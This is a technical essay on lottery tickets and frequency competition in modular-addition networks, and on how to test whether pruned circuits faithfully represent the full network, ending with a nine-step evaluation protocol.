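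If tickets with fresh weights were slow, the result would be harder to interpret because it could mean that the original values matter individually or only that their signs do, as Zhou and colleagues found in image networks. Testing tickets with new magnitudes but the original signs would distinguish the two.

Slow learning after a shuffle would show that positions matter, but a shuffle both removes the waves and changes how many connections each neuron has. Shuffling only within each neuron's own list of weights would keep those counts the same.

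The third control tests whether the shape of the network, viewed as a graph, could explain the ticket's advantage. Minegishi and colleagues report that, as test accuracy rises, the average path between the graph's nodes becomes longer and the nodes cluster less. Moving the rows changes only which number each input node stands for, so every such measure of the starting network stays the same. If the altered ticket lost its advantage, the shape of the graph could not explain that advantage, and the waves would be the likely cause.

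### A frequency as a lottery ticket

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the lottery takes place inside a single neuron. A random list of weights contains every frequency, each with its own size and phase. After training, one frequency dominates. Its "ticket" consists of three numbers from the start of training:

- the size α of its wave in the neuron's incoming weights
- the size β of its wave in the outgoing weights
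- the phase mismatch D = 2φ − ψ, where φ is the incoming phase and ψ the outgoing one

The mismatch is zero when the outgoing phase is twice the incoming phase, as the trigonometric algorithm requires. For a neuron that squares its input, the paper derives how fast the three numbers change:

rate of α = 2p αβ cos D

rate of β = p α² cos D

rate of D = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper's main text prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its appendix derives a plus.)

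In the first two equations, a wave grows when its mismatch is under 90° and shrinks when it is over 90°. In the third, the mismatch moves towards zero. Better alignment speeds up growth, and larger waves align faster, so an early advantage compounds.

The starting weights are small, so the network gives all p answers nearly equal probability. Under that condition, neither the neurons nor the frequencies affect one another, and each frequency's equations contain only its own sizes and phases. The paper calls the process a competition, but at this stage one frequency wins by growing faster, without holding the others back.

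### Two frequencies in one neuron

In an example with p = 23, two frequencies start with α = β = 0.02, a starting size the paper uses in its simulations. The first has a mismatch of 30° and the second 90°. At the start, the first wave grows at 87% of the fastest possible rate, since cos 30° is about 0.87, and the second doesn't grow. Solving the equations gives the following sizes for the outgoing waves, as multiples of their starting size.

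| Time | First wave | Its mismatch | Second wave | Its mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30° | 1 | 90° |
| 0.65 | 1.6 | 4° | 1.3 | 21° |
| 1.16 | 5 | 0.1° | 2.4 | 2° |
| 1.27 | 10 | under 0.1° | 3.0 | 1° |
| 1.33 | 20 | under 0.1° | 3.6 | 0.7° |

By time 1.16, both waves are almost perfectly aligned, so their phases no longer slow the second wave's growth. The second wave still falls further behind because each wave's growth depends on the square of its size. The first wave doubles from 10 to 20 while the second grows by less than a fifth.

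A wave with a better phase can still lose if it starts smaller. Under these equations, a wave that starts larger in both lists by some factor goes through the same stages faster by the same factor. If the second wave started 20% larger, it would narrowly overtake the first, despite its 90° mismatch. In a random list of weights, some frequencies differ in size by much more than 20%, so both phase and starting size matter.

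### What the theorem proves

Corollary 6.1 of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* covers a simpler case, in which every frequency starts at the same size κ and only the phases are random. The winner is then the frequency with the smallest mismatch. Let ε be the largest acceptable ratio between any other outgoing wave and the winner's. The time needed to reach it is at most of the order of

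π² p^(−(2c+3)) / κ + [(c + 1) log p + log(1/(1 − ε))] / [pκ (1 − 2c²π² (log p / p)²)]

The first term covers the short period in which the leader gets ahead, and the second covers the accelerating growth that follows. The constant c sets the probability that the result holds, which is at least about 1 − p^(−c), ignoring logarithmic factors. For fixed c and ε, the time is roughly proportional to log p/(pκ), so larger starting weights shorten this time.

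The proof assumes squaring neurons, training on all p² pairs and gradient descent in infinitely small steps. It also simplifies training by treating the outputs as uniform and ignoring the resulting errors. This approximation fails once the weights grow large, so smaller starting weights let one frequency get further ahead before that happens. The theorem assumes all starting sizes are equal, so the claim that a larger starting size helps is based on the growth equations and simulations.

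With ReLU neurons, the frequencies do not evolve fully independently. In the paper's experiments, neurons that started with one frequency kept it as the dominant one, but small components appeared at its multiples. For the incoming weights, the analysis predicts that the push towards the r-th multiple falls as 1/r², so the push towards three times the main frequency is about a ninth as strong as the push towards the main frequency itself. The competition between frequencies should therefore end similarly, though less cleanly.

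### How the losing frequencies disappear

Under these equations, aligned losers keep growing, but more slowly than the winner, so something else has to remove them. In the grokking experiment of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, strong weight decay removed them from a network trained to add modulo 23 on 75% of the pairs.

By step 2,200, the network had memorised the training pairs. Most of its neurons already had a leading frequency, with smaller waves at many others. Test accuracy was about 70%, but this came from pairs whose reverse was in the training set, because the network gives 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same scores. It failed on every pair that was new in both orders. Until about step 10,000, the loss kept the leading waves growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss dropped sharply. After that, the gradient was almost zero, and weight decay slowly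 removed what remained of the smaller waves.

The leading frequencies were thus present before the network could generalise, as in Swaroop's perceptrons. Weight decay then removed the other frequencies from each neuron while leaving the neuron in use, much as Liu and Lu's frequency filter did.

### Competition in a shared embedding

Minegishi and colleagues' perceptron has a trainable embedding in front of its neurons, so its frequencies may compete there as well. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied this competition in perceptrons with a 128-dimensional embedding for each number and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At p = 59, the random initial embedding contains all 29 frequencies, but all except three to five usually shrink to almost nothing during training.

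To test whether the starting embedding decides which frequencies survive, researchers fixed ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other weights and the training pairs. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the strength of one frequency by hand. It survived nearly every time when they made it much stronger than the others, and rarely when they made it much weaker. This is good evidence that starting strength affects survival and isn't merely correlated with it.

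Frequencies that start out stronger are more likely to survive, but starting strength alone doesn't determine which ones do. A further test used starting embeddings with two strong frequencies and all the others close to zero. The strongest always survived, but sometimes a near-zero frequency grew and survived instead of the second strongest. Frequencies that grew quickly in the first few steps also survived more often. A classifier given both starting strength and this early growth was right 83.8% of the time. That accuracy is hard to judge, because if three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency dies would be right about 83% to 90% of the time.

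Ding and colleagues fitted equations in which each frequency's growth depends on the strength of the others, and found that some pairs helped each other and some hindered each other. The networks needed about three frequencies together to bring the loss near zero. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the networks failed to generalise. A larger embedding let more frequencies survive.

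Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies that survive training to winning lottery tickets. The comparison is inexact because researchers can list the possible frequencies before training, but need a trained network to find a mask. Also, the original lottery ticket hypothesis is only that winning tickets exist, whereas a frequency's strength helps predict whether it will survive.

### Whether one kind of ticket explains the other

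A grokked ticket is a set of connections with their starting values. In the second sense, a ticket is a frequency that starts out strong or well aligned. The following account would connect the two senses, but it is an inference, and no experiment described here has tested it.

Some frequencies have an advantage in the starting weights and come to dominate during the first training run. The trained weights form waves at these frequencies, and magnitude pruning keeps the positions near the peaks and troughs, where the weights are largest. Resetting the remaining weights to their starting values restores the original advantage, and the mask increases it. The second run is fast because the selection of frequencies is already partly settled and pruning has removed many of the weights that the network would have used to memorise the training data.

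The settings Minegishi and colleagues used give this account some support. Apart from adding the gradient's contribution, their optimiser multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each update. If each epoch is one update, only about a hundred-billionth of a starting value is left after 25,000 epochs, too little to make a weight large. The starting weights can therefore affect the mask only through their influence on training, which is known to include influence on the choice of frequencies.

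The account also fits the finding that tickets from early masks generalised partly. Before the network generalises, its waves are already forming but are mixed with memorisation, so a mask from that time should capture them only partly.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) presents a similar view on a different task. It uses toy networks whose features are easier to read than those of ordinary networks, and describes a ticket as a set of early features already close to the network's final features. In terms of weights, such a ticket is a mask and its starting values, and the mask alone is not enough. If the same holds for modular addition, grokked tickets should lose much of their advantage with new starting weights.

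But masking also disturbs the head start it is supposed to preserve. If a mask keeps 40% of a random list of weights, chosen without regard to their values, the strength and phase of each frequency before and after masking have a correlation of only 0.63. A frequency with a head start in the full list may therefore not have one in the masked list. According to the toy-model paper, pruning also changes the features themselves. A grokked network's mask is periodic rather than random, and this pattern may make up for the loss. If so, the mask would matter more than the original head start.

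The size of the embedding is another reason to doubt that the starting values matter much. Ding and colleagues point out that if a random embedding has at least p dimensions, then for every frequency some combination of those dimensions reproduces the wave exactly. When they froze random embeddings and trained only the rest of the network, the test loss was sharply lower once the dimension exceeded p. Minegishi and colleagues' embedding has 500 dimensions for 67 numbers. Even with 60% of its entries removed, it could probably still supply every frequency, so their starting weights would contain plenty of usable tickets. The theory of the race within neurons also assumes small starting weights and neurons that square their input, while their perceptron had ordinary starting weights and ReLU.

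Checking whether a ticket recovers the original frequencies would be easy. At p = 67 there are 33 frequencies. If the original network used five and the ticket chose five at random, they would share fewer than one on average, and the chance of all five matching would be about 1 in 237,000. A single pair of networks could therefore show that the match was not due to chance. To show that the mask was responsible, researchers would also have to retrain the full network from the same starting weights on a different set of training pairs, because Ding and colleagues' results suggest that some frequencies would return without a mask.

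Modular addition lets researchers separate the mask's influence from that of the starting weights. Doubling every number mod p preserves addition, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Researchers could therefore move the mask entries for each input a to input 2a, and those for each answer c to answer 2c, without moving the starting weights. The moved mask would suit addition as well as before, but a pattern made by a wave at frequency k = 6 would now fit a wave at k = 3. The mask would have determined the retrained ticket's frequency if the ticket used k = 3, and the starting weights would have determined it if the ticket used k = 6.

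## Whether a pruned circuit represents what the full network computes

Researchers who prune a network usually want to conclude that the full network adds the same way as the circuit they found. "Faithful" can refer to several degrees of resemblance between the two, so anyone who calls a circuit faithful should state which degree they measured.

### Four claims and two further demands

A researcher might claim that a circuit matches the full network in its accuracy, its answer on each input, its scores for all answers, or its internal steps. Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs its own measurement.

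| Claim | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Same accuracy | Share of right answers in each |
| Same answer on each input | Share of inputs on which the answers match, counted separately where the full network is right and where it is wrong |
| Same scores for all answers | Correlation between the two tables of scores, or the difference between the output probabilities |
| Same internal steps | Share of cases in which the same change to an intermediate value has the same effect on both outputs |

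Equal accuracy does not guarantee that a pruned circuit gives the same outputs as the full network. If each gets 8 of 384 test pairs wrong and their errors fall on different pairs, they disagree on 16 pairs.

Researchers use interchange interventions to compare the internal steps of a pruned circuit and the full network. They run each network on one input, such as 3 + 5, but replace one intermediate value with the value it takes on another input, such as 3 + 9. If the two go through the same steps, this replacement should change both outputs in the same way.

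A good circuit should also be complete, which means that nothing important is left outside it, and minimal, which means that nothing inside it is idle. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness and completeness with the same kind of fraction:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, M is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything removed. For faithfulness, C is the circuit alone, and the ideal value is 1. For completeness, C is everything except the circuit, and the ideal value is 0. To test minimality, researchers remove parts of the circuit and check that performance falls.

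### One frequency out of eleven

A pruned circuit can choose the same answers as the full network but by a much smaller margin. For example, an idealised network at p = 23 scores each answer c by summing cos(2πk(a+b−c)/23) over all 11 frequencies, k = 1 to 11. The right answer scores 11 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, a margin of 11.5. If pruning keeps only k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.963, a margin of about 0.037.

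The full network and the pruned circuit both answer all 529 inputs correctly, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.30. This is because the pruned circuit keeps one frequency, and each frequency accounts for one eleventh of the variance in the full network's scores.

| Test | All 11 frequencies | Only k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Margin | 11.5 | 0.037 |
| Probability of the right answer | 99.98% | 9.3% |
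| Answer to 3 + 5 when the k = 1 wave comes from 3 + 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Accuracy after deleting k = 1 | 100% | Chance |

Scale only partly explains the small circuit's low probability for the right answer. Multiplying all its scores by 11, so that the right answer scores 11 again, raises that probability only to 36%. The small circuit also misrepresents how the full network scores wrong answers. It ranks a + b + 1 and a + b − 1 just behind the right answer, while the full network gives all 22 wrong answers the same score.

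The interchange intervention most clearly distinguishes the full network from the small circuit. Replacing one wave doesn't change the full network's answer, because the other ten frequencies still favour 8, but that wave determines the small circuit's answer.

The circuit is also incomplete. The ten frequencies it omits are enough to add every pair correctly, with a margin of about 9.5. With accuracy as the measure m, the circuit has a perfect faithfulness of 1 but also a completeness score of 1, the worst possible, since lower is better. With the margin as m, its faithfulness is 0.003 and its completeness 0.83. The small circuit is sufficient for addition, but it leaves out most of what produces the full network's scores.

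Even identical scores wouldn't prove that two networks work alike. A lookup table that stores 11 for the right answer to each pair and −0.5 for the others has the same scores as the eleven-frequency network, so only a test of the internal steps can distinguish them.

### Whether the circuit repeats the full network's mistakes

When the full network makes mistakes, a faithful circuit should make the same ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on circuits from language models. In one task, indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which one person gives something to another. Four circuits for this task, found by hand or by automated methods, chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Agreement on the wrong answers was low even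 for circuits found by searching for a match to the model's full output probabilities.

Part of the gap in such tests can arise because a model's errors tend to be close decisions, which small disturbances can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that had equally small margins. A gap remained for every circuit on the name task, but several gaps on other tasks narrowed.

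Restoring 63 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence to the circuit found by hand raised the share of the model's errors that it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points on those prompts. The original circuit had therefore omitted parts that mattered mostly when the model was wrong.

A fully trained modular addition network may make no errors for a pruned circuit to reproduce, which makes agreement an easy test. Some of Sager and colleagues' networks do make errors. Their equalised perceptron with 256 neurons per layer gets about 8 of its 384 test pairs wrong, and a circuit pruned to 95% accuracy gets about 19 wrong. The two would agree on 97% of the pairs if the circuit repeated all eight mistakes and on 93% if it repeated none. Because these overall scores are so close, researchers should count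 the errors separately.

Circuits that outperform their networks, such as Liu and Lu's filtered perceptrons, are also unfaithful in this sense, because they don't repeat the mistakes.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement on a single input is weak evidence, because two very different functions can give the same output on one input. Modular addition has an advantage over language here, because a researcher can compare the pruned circuit's answers with the full network's on all p² inputs.

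### The trigonometric fit before and after pruning

Sager and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether pruning preserves the trigonometric algorithm. They measure the share of variance in a network's scores that waves in a + b − c explain, using all frequencies together as Varma and colleagues do. A share of 1 means the scores depend only on how far each answer is from the right one.

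They compared this trigonometric fit in full networks and in the circuits that greedy pruning left at 95% test accuracy.

| Network | Neurons before pruning | Fit, full network | Fit, pruned circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, reference | 256 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Perceptron, equalised | 256 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Perceptron, decayed gains | 256 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Perceptron, AdamW | 256 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
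| Perceptron, reference | 2,048 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Perceptron, equalised | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Perceptron, decayed gains | 2,048 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Transformer, reference | 4,096 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, equalised | 4,096 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

In the perceptrons, pruning changed the fit by at most 0.11, and Sager and colleagues conclude that the pruned circuits keep the Fourier structure of the full networks. In the transformer, the fit fell from 0.99 to 0.44, which they note is still within the range of 0.42 to 0.68 they found in unpruned networks trained with other learning rules.

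That comparison shows that a fit of 0.44 is compatible with the trigonometric algorithm, but not that the pruned circuit represents this transformer, because the networks in the range are perceptrons and the full transformer had a fit of 0.99. The range isn't a firm boundary either, since the table includes full perceptrons with fits of 0.36 and 0.90.

The two fits also limit how similar the transformer's scores can be before and after pruning. Nearly all the variance in the full network's scores follows a + b − c, while more than half of the variance in the pruned circuit's scores doesn't. Their correlation can therefore be no higher than

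√(0.99 × 0.44) + √(0.01 × 0.56) = 0.73

At 95% accuracy, the pruned transformer usually gives the same answer as the full transformer, but it doesn't reproduce the full transformer's scores. Even in the best case, the full transformer's scores would explain only about 54% of the variance in the pruned transformer's scores. Part of this mismatch could be harmless, because adding the same offset to the scores of all 31 answers would lower the fit without changing which answer is chosen.

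A network can have a low fit without having switched to another algorithm. A perfectly balanced group of three squaring neurons has a fit of only 0.67, because its scores shrink when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. Deleting one of the three neurons lowers the fit to 0.30, because the offset and mirror terms no longer cancel. Pruning may have had the same effect in the transformer, where it removed most of the neurons that cancelled each other's unwanted terms. In the perceptrons, the second hidden layer stayed intact and could have suppressed some of the uncancelled terms.

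A pruned perceptron could lose several frequencies with no change in its fit, because the measure pools all the frequencies. In the example at p = 23, the full network and the one-frequency circuit both have a fit of exactly 1. A large change in fit proves that the scores have changed, but the scores may also have changed when the fit stays nearly the same.

A better standard might be that a pruned circuit should resemble its own network more closely than two separately trained networks resemble each other. In Sager and colleagues' data, the scores of two reference perceptrons, trained on the same pairs from different random starting weights, had a correlation of about 0.45. The one-frequency circuit, with a correlation of 0.30, would fail this standard, although the comparison is rough because the moduli differ.

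### Neurons that change their role

Pruning can also alter what the remaining parts do. A 2026 post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the learned-mask experiments of Gao and colleagues on language models whose weights are mostly zero. It confirmed that these models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, but also found several signs that the circuits misrepresented the models.

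In one task, the model had to predict "he" or "she" to match a name. The full model used an attention pattern to find the name, but the pruned circuit spread its attention evenly over all the words. In another circuit, one unit that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning. The pruning method even found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit needed about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real task.

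The post's strongest evidence came from running the search 100 times with different random settings. The search prompts always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Many of the 77 runs that reached the required loss produced circuits that failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in such cases, so it couldn't have been using the same rule as those circuits.

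How much this worry applies to modular addition depends on the architecture and the type of mask. In a perceptron with one hidden layer, each neuron receives its input directly from a and b, so deleting other neurons doesn't change its activity on any input and can't give it a new role. In Sager and colleagues' perceptrons, neurons in the second hidden layer receive their input from the pruned layer, so their roles can change. Removing attention heads from a transformer could also change what its neurons compute.

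A mask over neurons is also unlikely to produce a nonsense sum such as a + b + 7 from a trained one-layer network. Each neuron's useful term peaks at a + b, and removing other neurons can't move that peak. A mask over individual weights can change the network in many more ways, so researchers should test whether it can produce the nonsense sum.

### What replaces the removed parts

Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers remove the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices, including whether to remove components or single connections and whether to replace their activity with zero, an average or the activity on a different input. No two of the seven earlier studies it reviews made the same choices.

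Miller and colleagues then tested a published GPT-2 circuit for the name task, measuring the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. The original researchers had found that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's gap. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead of whole components, the median rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Using activity from other prompts instead of averages lowered the percentage recovered, as did removing activity at every word position. Results varied widely between prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

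Miller and colleagues describe a case in which the correct circuit depends on what replaces a removed connection's signal. They examined a small transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates what proportion of the preceding letters are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit if its signal is replaced with zero, which destroys the position information, but can be left out if the replacement is the signal from another input, which changes nothing. They conclude that the method of removal is part of the definition of the task.

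Neurons for modular addition contribute constants too, since a squaring neuron's average activity is above zero. In the three-neuron network at p = 23 and k = 1, removing the neuron with phase 0° by setting its activity to zero leaves 138 of the 529 answers right, or 26%. Setting it to its average instead leaves 110 right, or 21%. Both versions are right on only 20 of the same pairs. With zero, the network is right whenever the sum is between 9 and 14. With the average, whether it is right also depends on the difference between a and b. Using the average does slightly more damage here, although it often does less.

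Testing methods by replacing activity can rank them in the opposite order from testing them by deleting parts. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared ten methods of ranking a language model's components. The methods that produced the most faithful circuits when researchers replaced activity tended to retain the least accuracy when used to prune the model (a rank correlation of −0.78). A method that is good at finding what a model uses may therefore be poor at choosing what to delete, and vice versa.

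### Statistical tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduced statistical tests of the criteria a circuit should meet. It applied three strict tests to six known circuits, two of which came from transformers compiled from programs.

| Test | What a circuit needs to pass | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often | Both compiled circuits |
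| Independence | After removing the circuit, the remaining performance is unrelated to the model's | Both compiled circuits and one for repeating earlier text |
| Minimality | Each connection matters more than most randomly added ones | The same three and one for completing program documentation |

The circuits for the name and year-comparison tasks passed none of these tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the name circuit and about half from the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. But both circuits did far better than chance, matching the model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of its connections.

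In the example at p = 23, the equivalence test would show that the one-frequency circuit is not equivalent to the full network. The full network has the wider margin on all 529 pairs, so the two don't outperform each other equally often. A comparison with random circuits would also show that the frequency k = 1 does no better than a random choice, because each of the other ten frequencies gives exactly the same margin when used alone.

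The independence test would be misleading here. The full network's margin is 11.5 on every pair, and a constant is statistically independent of everything, so the one-frequency circuit would pass even though the rest of the network still adds perfectly. The test is more useful for trained networks, whose margins vary, but measuring directly how well the rest of the network adds is safer.

### Several circuits in one network

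Even if a circuit passes many tests, other circuits in the same network may pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched small perceptrons exhaustively for every explanation that met common standards. In one network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They could assign logical operations to each circuit's neurons in about 536 consistent ways on average.

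They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations. None of the networks had only one interpretation.

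The idealised addition network has the same problem. Any non-empty set of its 11 frequencies gets every answer right, which gives 2,047 perfect circuits. The 11 single-frequency circuits share no parts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it strong non-uniqueness when two faithful circuits hardly overlap. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because all 11 are equally small.

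This is less serious than in the XOR network because the algorithm is known. All 2,047 circuits add angles and score answers by a cosine of w(a+b−c), so they use the same method and differ only in their frequencies. A researcher who found any one of them could correctly conclude that the network contains the trigonometric algorithm, but not that it relies on those frequencies alone. Requiring a circuit to reproduce the full network's scores would eliminate every circuit except the one with all eleven frequencies.

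Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable if each one lets researchers predict and control the network. The one-frequency circuit meets only part of this standard, because it predicts every answer but wrongly predicts that changing one wave will change the full network's answer.

### Whether redundant copies matter

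If a network has dozens of neurons doing nearly the same thing, a circuit with a few of them may be the better explanation. Gao and colleagues took this view when they simplified a circuit by hand, merging apparently redundant units into one and rescaling it. They warned that merging can hide superposition, in which units that look alike also carry different information, but thought the redundancy was harmless in their case. Gromov describes extra neurons as redundant copies of the same features, which supports the same approach for addition.

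The opposing view is that the copies are part of what the network computes. They can widen the margin and help the network withstand the loss of neurons, and a circuit without them can't explain either effect.

These views conflict less if researchers distinguish between removing some of the neurons at a frequency and removing the whole frequency. Suppose a network has 48 squaring neurons at one frequency, with equal strength and evenly spread phases. A balanced group of three, with outgoing weights 16 times as large, produces exactly the same scores on every input. Without the rescaling, the three neurons' scores are one sixteenth as large but in the same proportions. Dropping a whole frequency changes those proportions, and no rescaling can restore them.

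The group of three therefore accurately represents how the 48 neurons choose an answer, but not how they respond to damage. At p = 23, deleting any one of the 48 leaves every answer right, while deleting one of the three makes most answers wrong. Researchers can reasonably drop copies when explaining the algorithm if the scores keep their proportions and they report what they merged. High accuracy does not justify dropping frequencies when the aim is to describe the full network.

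In trained ReLU networks, unlike in this example, the copies differ in size and phase, and many have a useful second frequency. Researchers therefore can't assume that neurons with the same main frequency are interchangeable, and have to compare the scores before and after merging them.

### A test protocol

No published study of a pruned modular addition network appears to include all these checks. The task is small enough that a researcher could run them together:

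1. Record the architecture, width, optimiser, weight decay and order of removal. Choose the mask using only the training pairs, then compare the circuit with the full network on all p² pairs. Keep any normalisation layers at the scaling factors they had in the full network. In the Anthropic Fellows post, normalisation amplified the small signal left after pruning, and fixing the factors led to much larger circuits.

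2. Count matching answers separately for the pairs that the full network gets right and wrong. If it makes no errors, repeat the test on a version saved earlier in training or on a network trained with some wrong labels. List the disagreements by a − b as well, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that averages can hide failures on single inputs, and pairs nearly opposite on the circle are the most likely to fail.

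3. Subtract each input's average score, since adding the same number to every answer changes nothing, and correlate the two tables of scores. Report the margins separately, because a correlation ignores scale. Use the correlation between independently trained networks as a minimum standard.

4. Measure the size of cos(w(a+b−c)) in the scores at every frequency, before and after pruning. Unlike the pooled trigonometric fit, this shows which frequencies the circuit has lost. Report the variance that no frequency explains, which reveals phases that no longer balance.

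5. Replace the wave at one frequency with its value from another pair, in the circuit and in the full network, and compare the changes in all the scores. In a one-layer transformer like the one that Nanda and colleagues studied, researchers can do this along the two directions of neuron activity that carry cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). These directions fit the expected waves closely but not perfectly, so the test should include the same replacement along random directions.

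6. Delete the circuit and test what remains. If the remainder still adds, prune it again to look for another circuit with no neurons in common with the first. Finding one would show that the original circuit is sufficient but not necessary.

7. Remove the circuit's neurons one at a time, then remove all the neurons of each frequency together, because single removals can miss an unnecessary group.

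8. Repeat the main tests with zero and average replacements, and with the removed neurons switched on and off at random. A commenter on the Anthropic Fellows post recommends random removal because a search can otherwise choose deletions whose effects happen to cancel. In an overparameterised addition network, some disruption is to be expected, since a random selection of neurons rarely has balanced phases, so random circuits of the same size should go through the same test.

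9. Run the search several times from different random settings, and also on random weights, on a network that has memorised random labels, and with a + b + 7 as the target. If the search finds equally small and accurate circuits in these cases, its success on the trained network says little about what that network had learned.
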